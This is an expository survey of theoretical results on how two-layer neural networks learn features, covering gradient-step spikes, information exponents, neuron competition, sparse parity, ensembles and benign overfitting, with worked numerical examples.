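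When training stops, the network matches every correct training label and disagrees with every flipped one. Its error on new data is at most the noise rate plus a term of order 1/√n. No classifier could do much better, since the new data also contains flipped labels. The proof relies on stopping at this point, and stopping can matter in practice too. In simulations with 15% of the labels flipped, longer training eventually fitted the flipped labels. Test accuracy then fell when there were many more examples than dimensions, but stayed at the optimal 85% when there were many more dimensions than examples.

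The favourable sample count depends on the inputs being clustered. Shi, Wei and Liang (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, reach a similar conclusion for inputs built from a dictionary of patterns. Early in training on these inputs, the network learns rough features and then improves them. But when the inputs are uniformly random instead, a broad class of efficient algorithms that includes SGD cannot learn the task even weakly.

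### Gaussian inputs and the spike

Standard Gaussian inputs have no clusters and vary equally in every direction, so only the labels can distinguish one direction from another. The usual problem in this setting is regression, where the label depends on a few hidden directions, such as g(u·x) for a single unit vector u, and the network has to find those directions.

Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, studied the first gradient step when the number of neurons p, the number of examples n and the dimension d are all large and in fixed proportion. The gradient for neuron j is its output weight aⱼ times the average of yσ′(wⱼ·x)x, where σ′ is the slope of the activation function. Split the slope into its average value c₁ and a remainder that depends on wⱼ. The average value contributes c₁aⱼβ̂, where

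β̂ = average of yx over the training examples

and this vector is the same for every neuron. In the limit the remainder is too small to matter. If the weight vectors are the rows of a matrix W, the step is therefore

W₁ = W₀ + η c₁ a β̂ᵀ + a negligible error

Every row moves along the same line, so the added matrix has rank one. The singular values of a random matrix such as W₀ lie close together in a continuous range called the bulk. A large enough rank-one addition produces one singular value outside the bulk, called a spike, whose singular vector points along β̂.

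The definition of β̂ determines what the spike contains. For the label g(u·x), the population average of yx is c·u, where c is the average of z g(z) for a standard Gaussian z. So β̂ points towards u if g has a linear part, meaning c is not zero. Sampling adds a random vector whose squared length is about d/n times the average of y². If the label is u·x, the alignment between β̂ and u is 0.71 when n = d and 0.95 when n = 10d.

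### What the step size decides

The learning rate determines whether the neurons acquire the alignment of β̂. Each weight vector starts with length about 1, and each output weight is about 1/√p, so a step with learning rate η moves a neuron's weight vector by about η/√p. With p = 10,000 neurons and η = 1, the vector moves by about 0.01, no more than its accidental initial alignment with any given direction. With η = √p = 100, it moves a distance comparable to its initial length.

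Ba and colleagues prove that the difference affects prediction. They train the output weights on fresh data after the step and compare the result with regression on the random initial features. With a learning rate that stays constant as the network grows, the step improves on the random features but cannot beat the best linear predictor on the raw inputs. With a learning rate of order √p, it can beat that predictor for some targets, along with a wide range of kernel methods, which are confined to linear prediction when n is proportional to d. A linear predictor can use β̂·x only linearly, but nonlinear neurons with a substantial component along β̂ can fit a curved function of it.

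A sequence of thresholds lies between these two cases. *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks* (Moniri and Hassani, 2026) describes earlier work in which the learning rate is p^α, and the training and test errors change qualitatively as α passes 1/4, 1/3, 3/8 and so on. Expanding the activation function in powers of the movement along β̂ gives the same thresholds. The square of β̂·x becomes as large as the random part of the features at α = 1/4, the cube at 1/3, and the fourth power at 3/8. Larger steps therefore let the network represent more complicated functions of β̂·x, but do not give it a second direction.

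### Removing the linear part

If the target has no linear part, as in the Gaussian version of XOR, y = x₁x₂, then β̂ is pure sampling noise. The gradient still contains information about x₁ and x₂ in the remainder that the spike formula omits.

Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, extract it with more data. Before training, they subtract the mean and an estimate of the linear part from the labels. They then take one gradient step with a learning rate of order √d, using weight decay to remove the initial weights. After that, they draw new random biases and train only the output weights. The final predictor adds the linear part back.

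With the linear part gone, the leading term in a neuron's gradient is proportional to Hw, where H is the average Hessian, the matrix of the target's second derivatives averaged over the inputs. For y = x₁x₂, H has a 1 in the two positions that link x₁ and x₂, and zeros everywhere else. A neuron with weights (0.012, −0.007, 0.003, …) therefore gets an update proportional to (−0.007, 0.012, 0, …), which has the first two weights swapped and zeros elsewhere. Similarly, for a parity neuron with k = 2, the sign of the gradient on one hidden entry depends on the neuron's weight on the other.

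In general, Hw lies in the space spanned by the hidden directions, and neurons with different initial weights get different vectors in that space. The step can therefore reveal several directions at once, which a spike along β̂ cannot do. But Hw is small because its size depends on how much of w already lies in the hidden space, which is of order 1/√d for a few hidden directions. The learning rate therefore has to be of order √d. The number of examples n must also exceed d², so that the sampling error in the gradient, which has length about √(d/n), is smaller than 1/√d.

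The preprocessing removes the linear part of the target because that part would contribute a term of constant size, about √d times larger than Hw, and turn every neuron towards the same direction. *How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time* (2023) proves more generally that one large step cannot make neurons specialise fully in the directions behind a higher-order part of the target unless something suppresses the lower-order parts first.

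To learn a polynomial of degree q in r hidden directions, the method of Damian and colleagues needs about d²r + d·r^q examples, while methods in the kernel regime need about d^q. With d = 10,000, r = 3 and q = 4, ignoring constants, that is about 300 million examples against 10¹⁶. At degree 2 the method has no advantage, because kernel methods also need only about d² examples. Learning another polynomial of the same degree in the same hidden directions then takes only about r^q examples, whatever the dimension, because the learned weights can be reused and only the output weights need retraining.

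### Targets that stay invisible

Damian and colleagues assume that the average Hessian covers every hidden direction. This assumption fails for a label such as y = z³ − 3z, where z = u·x. The average of yz is 3 − 3 = 0, so there is no linear part, and the second derivative, 6z, also averages to zero. Neither β̂ nor Hw therefore points towards u. The step can also reveal only part of a target. If the label is x₁x₂ + x₃³ − 3x₃, it reveals the first two inputs but not the third.

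The assumption rules out some functions that are hard to learn. For any degree q, Damian and colleagues construct a family of degree-q polynomials that violate it, each depending on one hidden direction. They show that any algorithm that learns this family only through noisy averages of the label times functions of the input needs those averages to be accurate to about d^(−q/4). If the noise is ordinary sampling error, this corresponds to at least d^(q/2) examples. They call this conversion heuristic because the lower bound allows the errors to be chosen adversarially, while sampling errors are random.

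A target's information exponent is the order of its lowest visible part. It is 1 if the target has a linear part, 2 if it has none but its average Hessian is nonzero, and 3 for z³ − 3z. The reasoning that gave d² extends to higher orders. For information exponent k, the useful part of a neuron's gradient is about d^(−(k−1)/2), since it depends on the (k − 1)th power of a tiny initial alignment. Sampling error still has length √(d/n). Setting the two equal gives n of order d^k. Moniri and Hassani cite this count for learning a function of one direction in a single step, and it is also the batch size in Barak and colleagues' theorem. For z³ − 3z in 10,000 dimensions, d^k is about 10¹² examples.

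One version of the parity calculation needed only d^(k−1) examples, because the hidden set consists of whole coordinates and it was enough to pick out the largest entries of the gradient. That isn't enough for a hidden direction at an arbitrary angle, because all d components of the vector have to be accurate together.

### A second step on the same data

A second step can do much better than this count suggests, but only if it reuses the examples from the first. Moniri and Hassani analyse two gradient steps on the hidden weights, with learning rates p^α₁ and p^α₂, where both exponents are below ½. As in Ba and colleagues' setting, p, n and d grow in proportion. The target is a sum of functions, each depending on one hidden direction, and these directions are mutually perpendicular.

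After the first step, every neuron has a component along β̂, so its slope σ′ now varies with the prediction ŷ = β̂·x. Expanding the slope in powers of ŷ gives a series of vectors in the second gradient:

β̂₂,ₖ = average of y ŷᵏ x, for k = 0, 1, 2, …

The vector for k = 0 is another estimate of the linear part. The others are new, and the kth one rises above the random bulk only if the steps are large enough. The number that do is α₂/(½ − α₁), rounded down, up to a limit set by the degree of the activation function. For example, if α₁ = 0.3 and α₂ = 0.4, the number is 2. If the exponents add up to less than ½, the number is zero, and two steps on the same data are equivalent to one step with the two learning rates added together.

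These vectors can contain new information even on fresh data. One example is the target y = x₁ + x₁x₂, which becomes a sum of the kind the theorems cover when the axes are rotated by 45 degrees. The first step finds x₁, so ŷ is roughly x₁ plus noise. The average of yŷx then has a component along x₂, because yŷ contains x₁²x₂. The second step therefore uses what the first step found to detect x₂, which has no linear effect of its own.

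For y = z³ − 3z, the first gradient step carries no signal about the direction z. On fresh data, the prediction ŷ is random noise unrelated to the label, and multiplying by its powers does not reveal the direction. Moniri and Hassani prove that a second step on fresh data never aligns with a direction whose function has no linear part in its Hermite expansion.

Reusing the data changes ŷ. Since β̂ is the average of yx over the training examples, it contains each example's contribution, yᵢxᵢ/n. The prediction for example i therefore includes the term yᵢ(xᵢ·xᵢ)/n, which is about (d/n)yᵢ because the squared length of xᵢ is close to d. This term does not vanish when n is proportional to d, so the first step has partly memorised the labels, and powers of ŷ now contain powers of y.

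For k = 2, the vector β̂₂,ₖ includes the average of y³x, multiplied by (d/n)². The component of that average along the hidden direction is the average of zy³, which is 324 for y = z³ − 3z, even though the average of zy is zero. For k = 1, the corresponding average, of zy², is zero by symmetry. The steps must therefore be large enough to bring out at least two new vectors.

Moniri and Hassani tested this case with 40,000 examples in 14,000 dimensions and a network of 20,000 tanh neurons. They used exponents of 0.3 and 0.4, or learning rates of about 20 and 53. After the second step on the same data, two singular values lay outside the bulk, and the singular vector of the second largest aligned with the hidden direction. When the second step used fresh data, no singular vector aligned with it. In both runs the largest singular value corresponded to β̂, which is noise for this target, so the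 largest spike in a weight matrix is not always a learned feature.

In 14,000 dimensions, d³ is nearly 3 × 10¹², so 40,000 examples is far fewer than a single step would need. The reduction comes from the dependence between the weights and the data that trained them, which is usually a nuisance. Proofs often avoid that dependence by drawing new examples at every step, but for this kind of target, doing so removes the mechanism that makes it possible to learn from so few examples.

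Reusing data does not help with every target. If the label stays the same when x changes sign, as with z² − 1 and x₁x₂, then so does every power of the label, and the average of x times any of these powers is zero. With n proportional to d, all the vectors β̂₂,ₖ miss the hidden directions of such targets, whether the data is fresh or reused. For Gaussian XOR, which is one of these targets, the gradient still contains the signal in the small term Hw that differs from neuron to neuron, but with so few examples the signal in a single step is smaller than the sampling error.

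## Why do some neurons win while others fade?

Two neurons in the same network can end up very different, even when they are trained on the same data with the same update rule. One turns towards a signal direction and grows, while the other stays close to its random starting weights or shrinks almost to zero. The neurons initially differ only in their weights, so those differences must determine which one grows.

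### A lead of 10%

While weights in the diagonal network are small, they grow in proportion to their size, so a weight that starts at 0.011 stays 10% larger than one that starts at 0.010.

Suppose instead that a weight's growth rate is proportional to the square of its size, du/dt = u². The solution is u(t) = u₀/(1 − u₀t), which becomes infinite at t = 1/u₀. At time 90, the weight that started at 0.010 has reached 0.1 and the one that started at 0.011 has reached 1.1, so the weight that started 10% larger is now 11 times as large. It becomes infinite just before time 91, when the other weight is still at 0.11.

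Squares and higher powers come from the activation function. Suppose an input contains a feature, a unit vector v, with strength c, and a neuron applies the function z^q. If u is the projection of the neuron's weights onto v, its output is (cu)^q, and the slope of that output with respect to u is proportional to u^(q−1). Growth is then proportional to u for q = 2, u² for q = 3 and u³ for q = 4. The target can have the same effect. For a target with information exponent 3, the useful part of a neuron's gradient depends on the square of its alignment. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models Beyond Small Initialization* that many proofs about small initial weights largely reduce to the equation du/dt = auᴾ, with P at least 1. Under this equation, a head start widens only when P is greater than 1.

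With du/dt = u³, a weight that starts at 0.011 becomes infinite at about t = 4,130, when a weight that starts at 0.010 has only reached 0.024. Dividing both starting values by ten makes this take a hundred times longer, but the slower weight still ends at 2.4 times its initial value, so smaller initial weights lead to a larger final gap.

Real weights do not become infinite, because growth slows once the output is large enough to fit the labels or the weight leaves the range in which the activation function behaves like a power function. The formula is still a good guide to which weight becomes large first.

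Features can also differ in strength. If du/dt = Su^(q−1), where S measures how strongly the feature appears in the data, a weight that starts at u₀ becomes infinite at time 1/((q − 2)Su₀^(q−2)). The winner is therefore the weight with the larger value of Su₀^(q−2). For q = 4, a feature that is twice as strong loses if the other feature's weight starts more than about 41% larger. *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) uses a version of this comparison for gradient descent, called the tensor power lemma after a tensor-decomposition algorithm whose steps have the same form. By this lemma, if the first weight's initial value exceeds the second's by a factor of (S₂/S₁)^(1/(q−2)), plus a small margin, the second is still at its initial scale, up to logarithmic factors, when the first reaches a constant size.

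### When one feature is enough

Allen-Zhu and Li wanted to explain why ensembles work. An ensemble averages the outputs of several networks, and it often predicts better than any of them, even when the networks differ only in their random initial weights and each fits the training data perfectly. They argue that a class often has several features that are each enough to recognise it. Most photographs of cars, for example, show both wheels and headlights, but some show only one of these.

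The simplest example has two classes with two features each. In each class, 80% of the examples contain both features, 10% contain only the first and 10% only the second. Every example also contains a faint trace of one feature from the other class. The theorem covers many classes, and its inputs consist of patches, most of which contain only noise. The network is convolutional, with a ReLU smoothed to behave like z⁴ near zero, and each class has its own group of neurons.

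Within each class, only neurons whose initial projection onto one of the two features is close to the largest in the group grow. Their number is at most a power of the logarithm of the number of classes, and every other neuron stays at its initial scale throughout training. By the tensor power lemma, the feature with the larger value of Su₀^(q−2) wins, where u₀ is now the largest initial projection onto that feature in the group. Near ties between features are uncommon because, among 1,000 random neurons, the largest projection onto a feature is about 3.2 standard deviations, and the largest projections onto two different features typically differ by about 10%.

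The losing feature does not catch up later. In the diagonal network, a second coordinate eventually grows because the first leaves part of the label unexplained. Here the winning feature is enough to classify all the examples that have both features, plus half of the others, or 90% in total. Once the network classifies these examples with a wide margin, they contribute almost nothing to the gradient. The remaining 10% are too few for the network to learn the missing feature from, so it memorises them from the noise in their patches. Training accuracy reaches 100%, but accuracy on new data stops at 90%.

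Formally, if a fraction μ of the data shows only one feature clearly, a single network has an error between 0.49μ and 0.51μ on new data. Networks with different random initializations learn different features. A modest number of them together learn all the features, so the ensemble's error falls to at most 0.001μ.

A weaker feature is less likely to win, but Allen-Zhu and Li prove that its chance is at least an inverse power of the number of neurons per class. Its chance falls as the network gets wider, because the largest of many random projections varies little from one initialization to the next. The ensemble theorem assumes a small number of neurons per class, so this chance does not become negligible.

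They also show that one network can learn all the features if it trains on the ensemble's outputs, a procedure called distillation. When an example of the first class contains a faint trace of a feature of the second, an ensemble that has learned that feature gives the second class a small positive score. A network that has missed the feature gives it a score of zero, so it must learn the feature to match the ensemble. The distilled network's error is also at most 0.001μ.

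Their experiments on photographs fit this account. They trained ten copies of a ResNet, a deep convolutional network, on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. For one version of the network, the single networks averaged 76.4% accuracy and their ensemble reached 81.1%. A single network distilled from the ensemble reached 79.0%. The sum of the ten networks, trained as one model, reached only 73.2%, so the ensemble's advantage did not come from its size. With kernel models, by contrast, joint training beat the ensemble in one comparison on CIFAR-10, a similar set with ten classes. The best single kernel model reached 64.4%, the ensemble 67.4% and joint training 69.4%, while distillation hardly helped.

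These accuracies don't show the race itself, because networks that settled on different features for some other reason could produce the same numbers. Another experiment more directly supports the assumption about the data, as it indicates that much of the evidence for a class is redundant. Allen-Zhu and Li took the output of an intermediate layer of a trained ResNet and trained new networks on only an eighth of its channels. In one case, the new networks' average accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.9%, but their ensemble's accuracy fell only from 82.6% to 82.2%.

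The proof also depends on the smoothed activation, with q at least 3. At q = 2, growth is proportional to size, so a 10% lead would stay at 10%, and the exponent 1/(q − 2) is undefined.

Recent papers find similar selection in other settings. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) considers neurons that could respond to several predictive coordinates. A neuron can balance between two of them only if it weights them equally, and that balance is unstable, so from a random start the neuron almost surely ends up specialising in one. *Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Learning under Imbalanced Data* (2026) studies contrastive learning, which trains a network to recognise which inputs belong together. For each feature, random initialisation produces a set of "lucky neurons" that project strongly enough onto it to become active. The others stay weakly aligned with it, and no neuron aligns well with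 more than a few features.

### Signs that have to agree

A large initial weight does not help a neuron that pushes the network's output in the wrong direction. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (Kou, Gu and colleagues, 2024) analyses a case where a neuron's survival depends only on signs.

The task is sparse parity with k hidden entries. Each neuron computes a(w·x)ᵏ, where every entry of w starts at +1 or −1 at random. The output weight a is also +1 or −1, and stays fixed. The loss is 1 − y f(x). Kou and colleagues train with sign gradient descent, which moves every weight by the same amount however large its gradient is, and they add weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a fixed fraction at each step. The update for weight j is

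wⱼ ← (1 − ηλ)wⱼ + η sign(Gⱼ)

where λ is the strength of the decay and Gⱼ is the average of k a y (w·x)^(k−1) xⱼ. If Gⱼ is smaller in size than a threshold ρ, the second term is zero and only the decay acts.

For k = 2, let the hidden entries be the first two, so that y = x₁x₂. Then G₁ is 2a times the average of x₁x₂x₁(w·x). Since x₁² = 1, this is the average of x₂(w·x), and the only term of w·x that does not average to zero against x₂ is w₂x₂. So G₁ = 2aw₂, and by the same argument G₂ = 2aw₁. For an irrelevant entry such as x₃, the average of x₁x₂x₃(w·x) is zero, because a single factor from w·x can cancel only one of the three entries. The updates are therefore

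w₁ ← (1 − ηλ)w₁ + η sign(aw₂)  and  w₂ ← (1 − ηλ)w₂ + η sign(aw₁)

for the signal weights, as long as they are above the threshold, and

wⱼ ← (1 − ηλ)wⱼ

for the noise weights. With general k, the gradient on a hidden entry is k! times a times the product of the other hidden weights, and the gradient on an irrelevant entry is still exactly zero. For the ReLU neuron of the previous section, the irrelevant entries had small but nonzero gradients, which is why that argument needed a Fourier gap.

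A neuron is good if a equals the product of the signs of its hidden weights, and bad if a has the opposite sign. For k = 2, aw₂ in a good neuron has the same sign as w₁, so gradient descent pushes each signal weight away from zero. In a bad neuron, it pushes both towards zero. Because the signs are random, half of the neurons are good on average.

Suppose that d = 100, η = 0.1 and λ = 1, and that the threshold is 0.3, the value Kou and colleagues used in their experiment with k = 2. At each step, decay shrinks a good neuron's signal weight from 1 to 0.9, and the push from the gradient returns it to 1, so it stays there throughout training. Each noise weight shrinks by 10% per step and falls below one millionth in size at step 132. The paper's general bound, (k + 1)ln(d)/(ηλ), gives about 138 steps.

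In a bad neuron, decay and the push act in the same direction. Its signal weights shrink in size from 1 to 0.8, 0.62, 0.458, 0.312, 0.181 and then 0.063. The gradient is then about 0.13, below the threshold, so the push stops and the weights continue to shrink by 10% per step. The threshold also keeps the push from carrying a small weight past zero. The noise weights decay too, so the whole neuron fades.

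The good neuron starts with two signal weights and 98 noise weights, all of equal size, so its alignment with its signal direction is 0.14. After 26 steps, its alignment is 0.91, though its signal weights have not changed. The amplification comes entirely from the shrinking noise weights, unlike in the diagonal network, where the signal grew and the noise barely changed.

After training, the surviving neurons compute the parity. For k = 2, they contribute terms such as (x₁ + x₂)² with a positive output weight and (x₁ − x₂)² with a negative one. The difference between the two squares is 4x₁x₂. The network needs good neurons with every pattern of signs in roughly equal numbers, so its width has to grow exponentially with k, but not with d.

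In Kou and colleagues' proof, all the good neurons grow together because sign descent makes every update the same size. With ordinary gradient descent, the update to a hidden weight would be proportional to the product of the other k − 1 hidden weights. For k ≥ 3, growth could then accelerate, and a few neurons could grow much faster than the rest. Kou and colleagues chose sign descent partly to avoid this.

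They prove that the method learns the parity in a number of steps proportional to k log(d), using about d^(k−1) examples in total, up to logarithmic factors. By their count, Barak and colleagues' theorem requires d^(k+1). For k = 4 and d = 100, that is a million examples instead of ten billion, ignoring constants and logarithms.

In small experiments, average test accuracy over ten runs was 99.69% for k = 2 (8 inputs, 12 neurons), 97.75% for k = 3 (16 inputs, 48 neurons) and 96.89% for k = 4 (20 inputs, 128 neurons). Plots of individual neurons showed the predicted pattern, with steady signal weights in good neurons and a general decline in bad ones. These results support the account of how each kind of neuron behaves. They do not test how the number of examples grows with d, because the inputs were so few and the dimension was different for each k.

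Two features of the method limit the result. The exponent k in the activation function zᵏ has to match the number of hidden entries, which a user would not normally know, and Kou and colleagues leave ReLU and sigmoid networks to future work. Sign descent also depends on the coordinate system. If the label depended on a direction that weighted every input differently, taking signs would discard the relative sizes that define that direction. Kou and colleagues acknowledge that unknown coordinate systems could limit the method.

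Bad neurons exist because the output weights are random. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, the output weights start at zero and training sets their signs very early. This would also help in Kou and colleagues' network with k = 2. The average of y(w·x)² there is 2w₁w₂, so an output weight that started at zero and was free to move would take the sign of w₁w₂, which makes the neuron good. Kou and colleagues extend their result to trainable output weights, but these start at +1 or −1 and have a lower learning rate.

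### Growth at the expense of others

A neuron can also shrink because others grow. Most proofs that assume small initial weights rule this out early in training, when neurons hardly interact. Zhou and colleagues study what changes when the weights start at the usual size, with each weight vector about one unit long.

Zhou and colleagues use a target that applies the same function along each of r mutually perpendicular hidden directions and sums the results. One example is |x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xᵣ| with Gaussian inputs. The network's output is an average over neurons, with each neuron's contribution proportional to its squared length. They call the average squared length the mass.

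The network first learns the mean of the target. The mean of its output depends only on the total mass, so the total stays almost constant after this step, and a neuron can gain mass only if others lose it. Mass first moves from irrelevant directions into the space spanned by the r hidden directions, and then from neurons that point between the hidden directions to neurons that point along one of them. The equations resemble the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use to model species that compete for the same resources. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the three stages end at times of order 1/r, 1 and r, so the last stage takes most of the training time.

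The proof requires at least d³ neurons and slightly more than d³ examples, where d is the number of inputs, and it modifies the training rule for a short interval. Zhou and colleagues saw the same sequence in a simulation that used ordinary gradient descent, with 100 inputs, 20 hidden directions, 250 neurons and 50,000 examples. With 100 inputs, the theorem requires at least a million neurons, so the behaviour also appears in much narrower networks than the theorem covers.

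### More neurons, more chances

With dense random weights, widening a network barely improves its best initial alignment. Widening helps more when most initial weights are zero, because a few neurons may then start with nonzero weights on exactly the right inputs. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea to study how a wide network can make up for a shortage of data.

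They again consider sparse parity, with ReLU neurons. Each neuron starts with weight 1 on s randomly chosen inputs and 0 on the rest. If the s chosen inputs include all k hidden inputs, the neuron's first gradient is the one Barak and colleagues calculated, with a majority over s inputs instead of d. Finding the hidden inputs then takes about s^(k−1) examples instead of d^(k−1). If two or more hidden inputs are missing, the population gradient is zero and the neuron learns nothing from the first step. If exactly one is missing, only the weight on that input has a nonzero gradient.

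The probability that a random set of s inputs contains all k hidden ones is roughly (s/d)ᵏ. For d = 101, k = 4 and s = 21, the probability is about one in 680. A neuron whose nonzero weights fall on exactly such a set needs about 110 times fewer examples than one with 101 nonzero weights, ignoring constants. A network with several thousand neurons will almost certainly contain a few of these, and because all the neurons train in parallel, no one has to identify them in advance.

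Edelman and colleagues prove that gradient descent then learns the whole parity, for even k and odd s, if the network has about (d/s)ᵏ neurons and (s/k)^(k−1)d² log(d) examples. Choosing s sets the balance between the two. For k = 4, ignoring constants and logarithms, the requirements are:

| Nonzero initial weights per neuron | Neurons | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| a fixed fraction of d | independent of d | d⁵ |
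| about √d | d² | d^3.5 |
| a constant number | d⁴ | d² |

Using more neurons reduces the number of examples needed but increases total computation, because the product of neurons and examples rises from d⁵ in the first row to d⁶ in the last.

If each neuron starts with s nonzero weights, where s is less than k, a lucky neuron is one whose s inputs all belong to the hidden set. Training then has to find only the other k − s inputs. For d = 100, k = 4 and s = 2, about one neuron in 825 qualifies. The remaining weights must be small rather than exactly zero, or the first gradient would vanish. For this case, Edelman and colleagues prove only that one step produces a part of the network that approximately computes the parity, not that further training would keep that part and remove the rest.

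They also give a lower bound on the resources any such scheme needs. It applies to gradient training in which each component of the gradient may have an error of up to τ, and an adversary may choose these errors, as in Damian and colleagues' lower bound. Estimating the gradient this precisely takes about 1/τ² examples. For training to succeed with probability δ on every parity, the product of parameters, steps and examples must be at least about δ/2 times the number of possible hidden sets. With 100 inputs and k = 10, there are about 1.7 × 10¹³ such sets. A network with 100,000 parameters trained for 10,000 steps then needs at least about 4,300 examples for a 50% chance of success, but only about 90 for a 1% chance. Around 50 error-free labels contain enough information to identify the set, so most of the 4,300 examples are needed only because of the limits of the training method.

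To test whether ordinary training shows the same trade-off, Edelman and colleagues ran about 200,000 training runs on parities with k = 3 and 4 and between 50 and 300 inputs. They varied the width from 10 to 100,000 neurons and the number of examples from 100 to a million, with 50 runs for each setting. A run counted as a success if its test error fell to 10% or less within 100,000 steps. Wider networks succeeded more often at every data size, apart from small reversals within the margin of error, and they could learn from far fewer than dᵏ examples. This held for both standard dense initial weights and sparse ones, although the theorems cover only the sparse case. Starting each neuron with two nonzero weights worked best, but Edelman and colleagues do not fully explain why.

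In some settings, adding more examples raised the success rate, then lowered it, then raised it again. Where these changes occurred depended on the weight decay. Edelman and colleagues do not try to explain the changes, and they say their results are too coarse to show exactly how the smallest workable data set depends on width.

A smaller experiment tested whether particular neurons are responsible. Researchers trained a network of 100 sparse neurons on a parity with 50 inputs and k = 5, and kept only the five neurons with the largest final weights. They then reset those five to their initial values and trained them alone. This small network learned quickly, even when the training examples arrived in a different random order, while most five-neuron networks with fresh random weights did not. The advantage must therefore have been present in the initial values of those five neurons.

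Edelman and colleagues then tried wide networks and sparse initial weights on 16 classification tasks with tabular data, such as credit records and measurements from physics. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, usually do well on such data, where each column has its own meaning and many columns are irrelevant. On the full data sets, the best neural network had a lower median error than the best random forest on seven tasks, a higher one on eight, and the same on one. The network's largest advantage was in predicting forest cover from maps, where its error was 6.3% and the random forest's was 19.1%.

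On small data sets, wider networks almost always did better, and sparse initial weights sometimes helped. But when only 1% of the training data was available, the random forest had the lower error on 14 of the 16 tasks. Networks with two or three hidden layers also nearly always beat those with one, but the theorems cover only networks with one. The benefit of sparse initial weights, like that of sign descent, depends on the relevant features being individual inputs. This is often a reasonable assumption for tables but not for photographs, where a single pixel rarely means anything by itself.

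## When does training amplify the signal, and when the noise in its own samples?

Reusing the same examples at every step can reveal directions that fresh data would miss, but it also lets a network lower its training loss by memorising. In the two-patch data of Cao and colleagues, every training input contains its own noise patch and the signal vector μ multiplied by the label. Suppose there are 1,000 inputs and each patch has a million entries. Random vectors in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so adding a multiple of one noise patch to a neuron's weights changes the neuron's output on that input but hardly changes it on the other 999. The network can therefore use each input's noise patch to fit its label without using the signal, and training may amplify each of these patches.

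### One coefficient for each sample

Each gradient step adds multiples of the training patches to the weights, so a neuron's weight vector always has the form

w = w₀ + γ μ/‖μ‖² + ρ₁ ξ₁/‖ξ₁‖² + … + ρₙ ξₙ/‖ξₙ‖²

where w₀ is the initial weight vector, ξᵢ is the noise patch of sample i, and ‖μ‖ is the length of μ. For a neuron with a negative output weight, the signal term has a minus sign. Cao and colleagues call this the signal-noise decomposition. Dividing by the squared lengths makes γ equal to the change in w·μ, and ρᵢ approximately equal to the change in w·ξᵢ. All the coefficients start at zero.

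The network has m neurons of each sign, with output weights fixed at 1/m and −1/m. The activation function σ(z) is zᑫ for positive z and zero otherwise, with q greater than 2. For a neuron with a positive output weight, one step of gradient descent gives

γ ← γ + (η/m) ‖μ‖² × average over all samples of gᵢ σ′(yᵢ w·μ)

ρᵢ ← ρᵢ + yᵢ (η/(nm)) ‖ξᵢ‖² gᵢ σ′(w·ξᵢ)

Here gᵢ is the factor g(x) from the logistic loss, evaluated at sample i. It approaches zero once the network fits the sample well.

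Every sample contains μ and can contribute to γ, but only sample i contributes to ρᵢ, and it makes up 1/n of the average loss. If its label is −1, ρᵢ falls until this neuron stops responding to ξᵢ, and then stops changing. A positive neuron can therefore memorise only samples with positive labels.

### Who gets large first

In the early phase gᵢ is nearly constant. Write u for w·μ and v for w·ξᵢ. Ignoring constants, the recursions become

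u ← u + (η/m) ‖μ‖² u^(q−1)  and  v ← v + (η/(nm)) ‖ξᵢ‖² v^(q−1)

Both show the accelerating growth described in the previous section, where a weight that grows at rate Su^(q−1) from u₀ takes a time proportional to 1/(Su₀^(q−2)) to become large. If the initial weights have standard deviation σ₀, then u starts near σ₀‖μ‖ and v near σ₀‖ξᵢ‖. Substituting these values gives the two times:

signal: m/(η σ₀^(q−2) ‖μ‖^q)  and  noise: nm/(η σ₀^(q−2) ‖ξᵢ‖^q)

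A noise patch whose d entries have standard deviation σₚ has length about σₚ√d. Cao and colleagues define the signal-to-noise ratio as SNR = ‖μ‖/(σₚ√d). In these terms, the noise takes n·SNR^q times as long to grow as the signal. Training amplifies the signal first if this number is well above 1, and the noise first if it is well below 1. The factor n appears because all n samples contribute to the signal's growth. Two of the q powers of SNR come from the squared lengths in the updates, and the other q − 2 come from the difference in starting values.

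For q = 3 and n = 1,000, the result depends strongly on the ratio:

| SNR | n·SNR³ | First to become large | Growth of the other by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.125 | noise | 14% |
| 0.1 | 1 | neither | equal |
| 0.2 | 8 | signal | 14% |

The figures in the last column assume continuous time instead of discrete steps, and typical starting values. If either the signal or the noise takes eight times as long to grow as the other, that is enough to leave the slower one close to its starting value. At an SNR of 0.05, the signal would grow faster than the noise only with more than 8,000 samples.

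These numbers show how the dividing line scales, but not exactly where it lies. For q = 3, the proof's condition for the signal to win contains a factor of 4,096, logarithms and an unspecified constant. It also requires d to be at least of order m⁴n⁴, up to logarithms, and for 1,000 samples n⁴ alone is 10¹².

### The end of the early phase

The recursions stop being accurate once some coefficient reaches a constant size, because the output is then large enough to change gᵢ. In the case where training amplifies the signal, the first stage of the proof lasts until the largest γ reaches 2. Cao and colleagues show that every noise coefficient stays below σ₀σₚ√d/2 for at least twice as long as this takes.

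From then on, whichever of the signal and the noise has grown faster reduces the gradient that drives the other. If it is the signal, its growth lowers every gᵢ, including the one that drives ρᵢ, because the signal appears in every sample. The noise coefficients do not shrink, but they grow slowly because their updates are multiplied by v^(q−1), which is still tiny, and by gᵢ, which is falling. Cao and colleagues sum the training loss over the remaining steps to show that their bound on the noise coefficients at most doubles. If the noise grows faster instead, the network fits each sample through its own noise patch, all the gᵢ fall, and the signal coefficient stays near its initial scale.

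In both cases the training loss can fall below any chosen ε. If n·SNR^q is large enough, the test loss (the average loss on new data) is at most 6ε + exp(−n²). This is called benign overfitting, because the network fits its training data almost perfectly and still predicts well. If n·SNR^q is small enough, the test loss stays above a fixed constant however small ε is, so the overfitting is harmful.

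The labels in this model are all correct, so the network can fit them using the signal alone. In the benign case it memorises almost nothing, so this is a rather weak test of whether memorisation is harmless.

### Flipped labels and an ordinary ReLU

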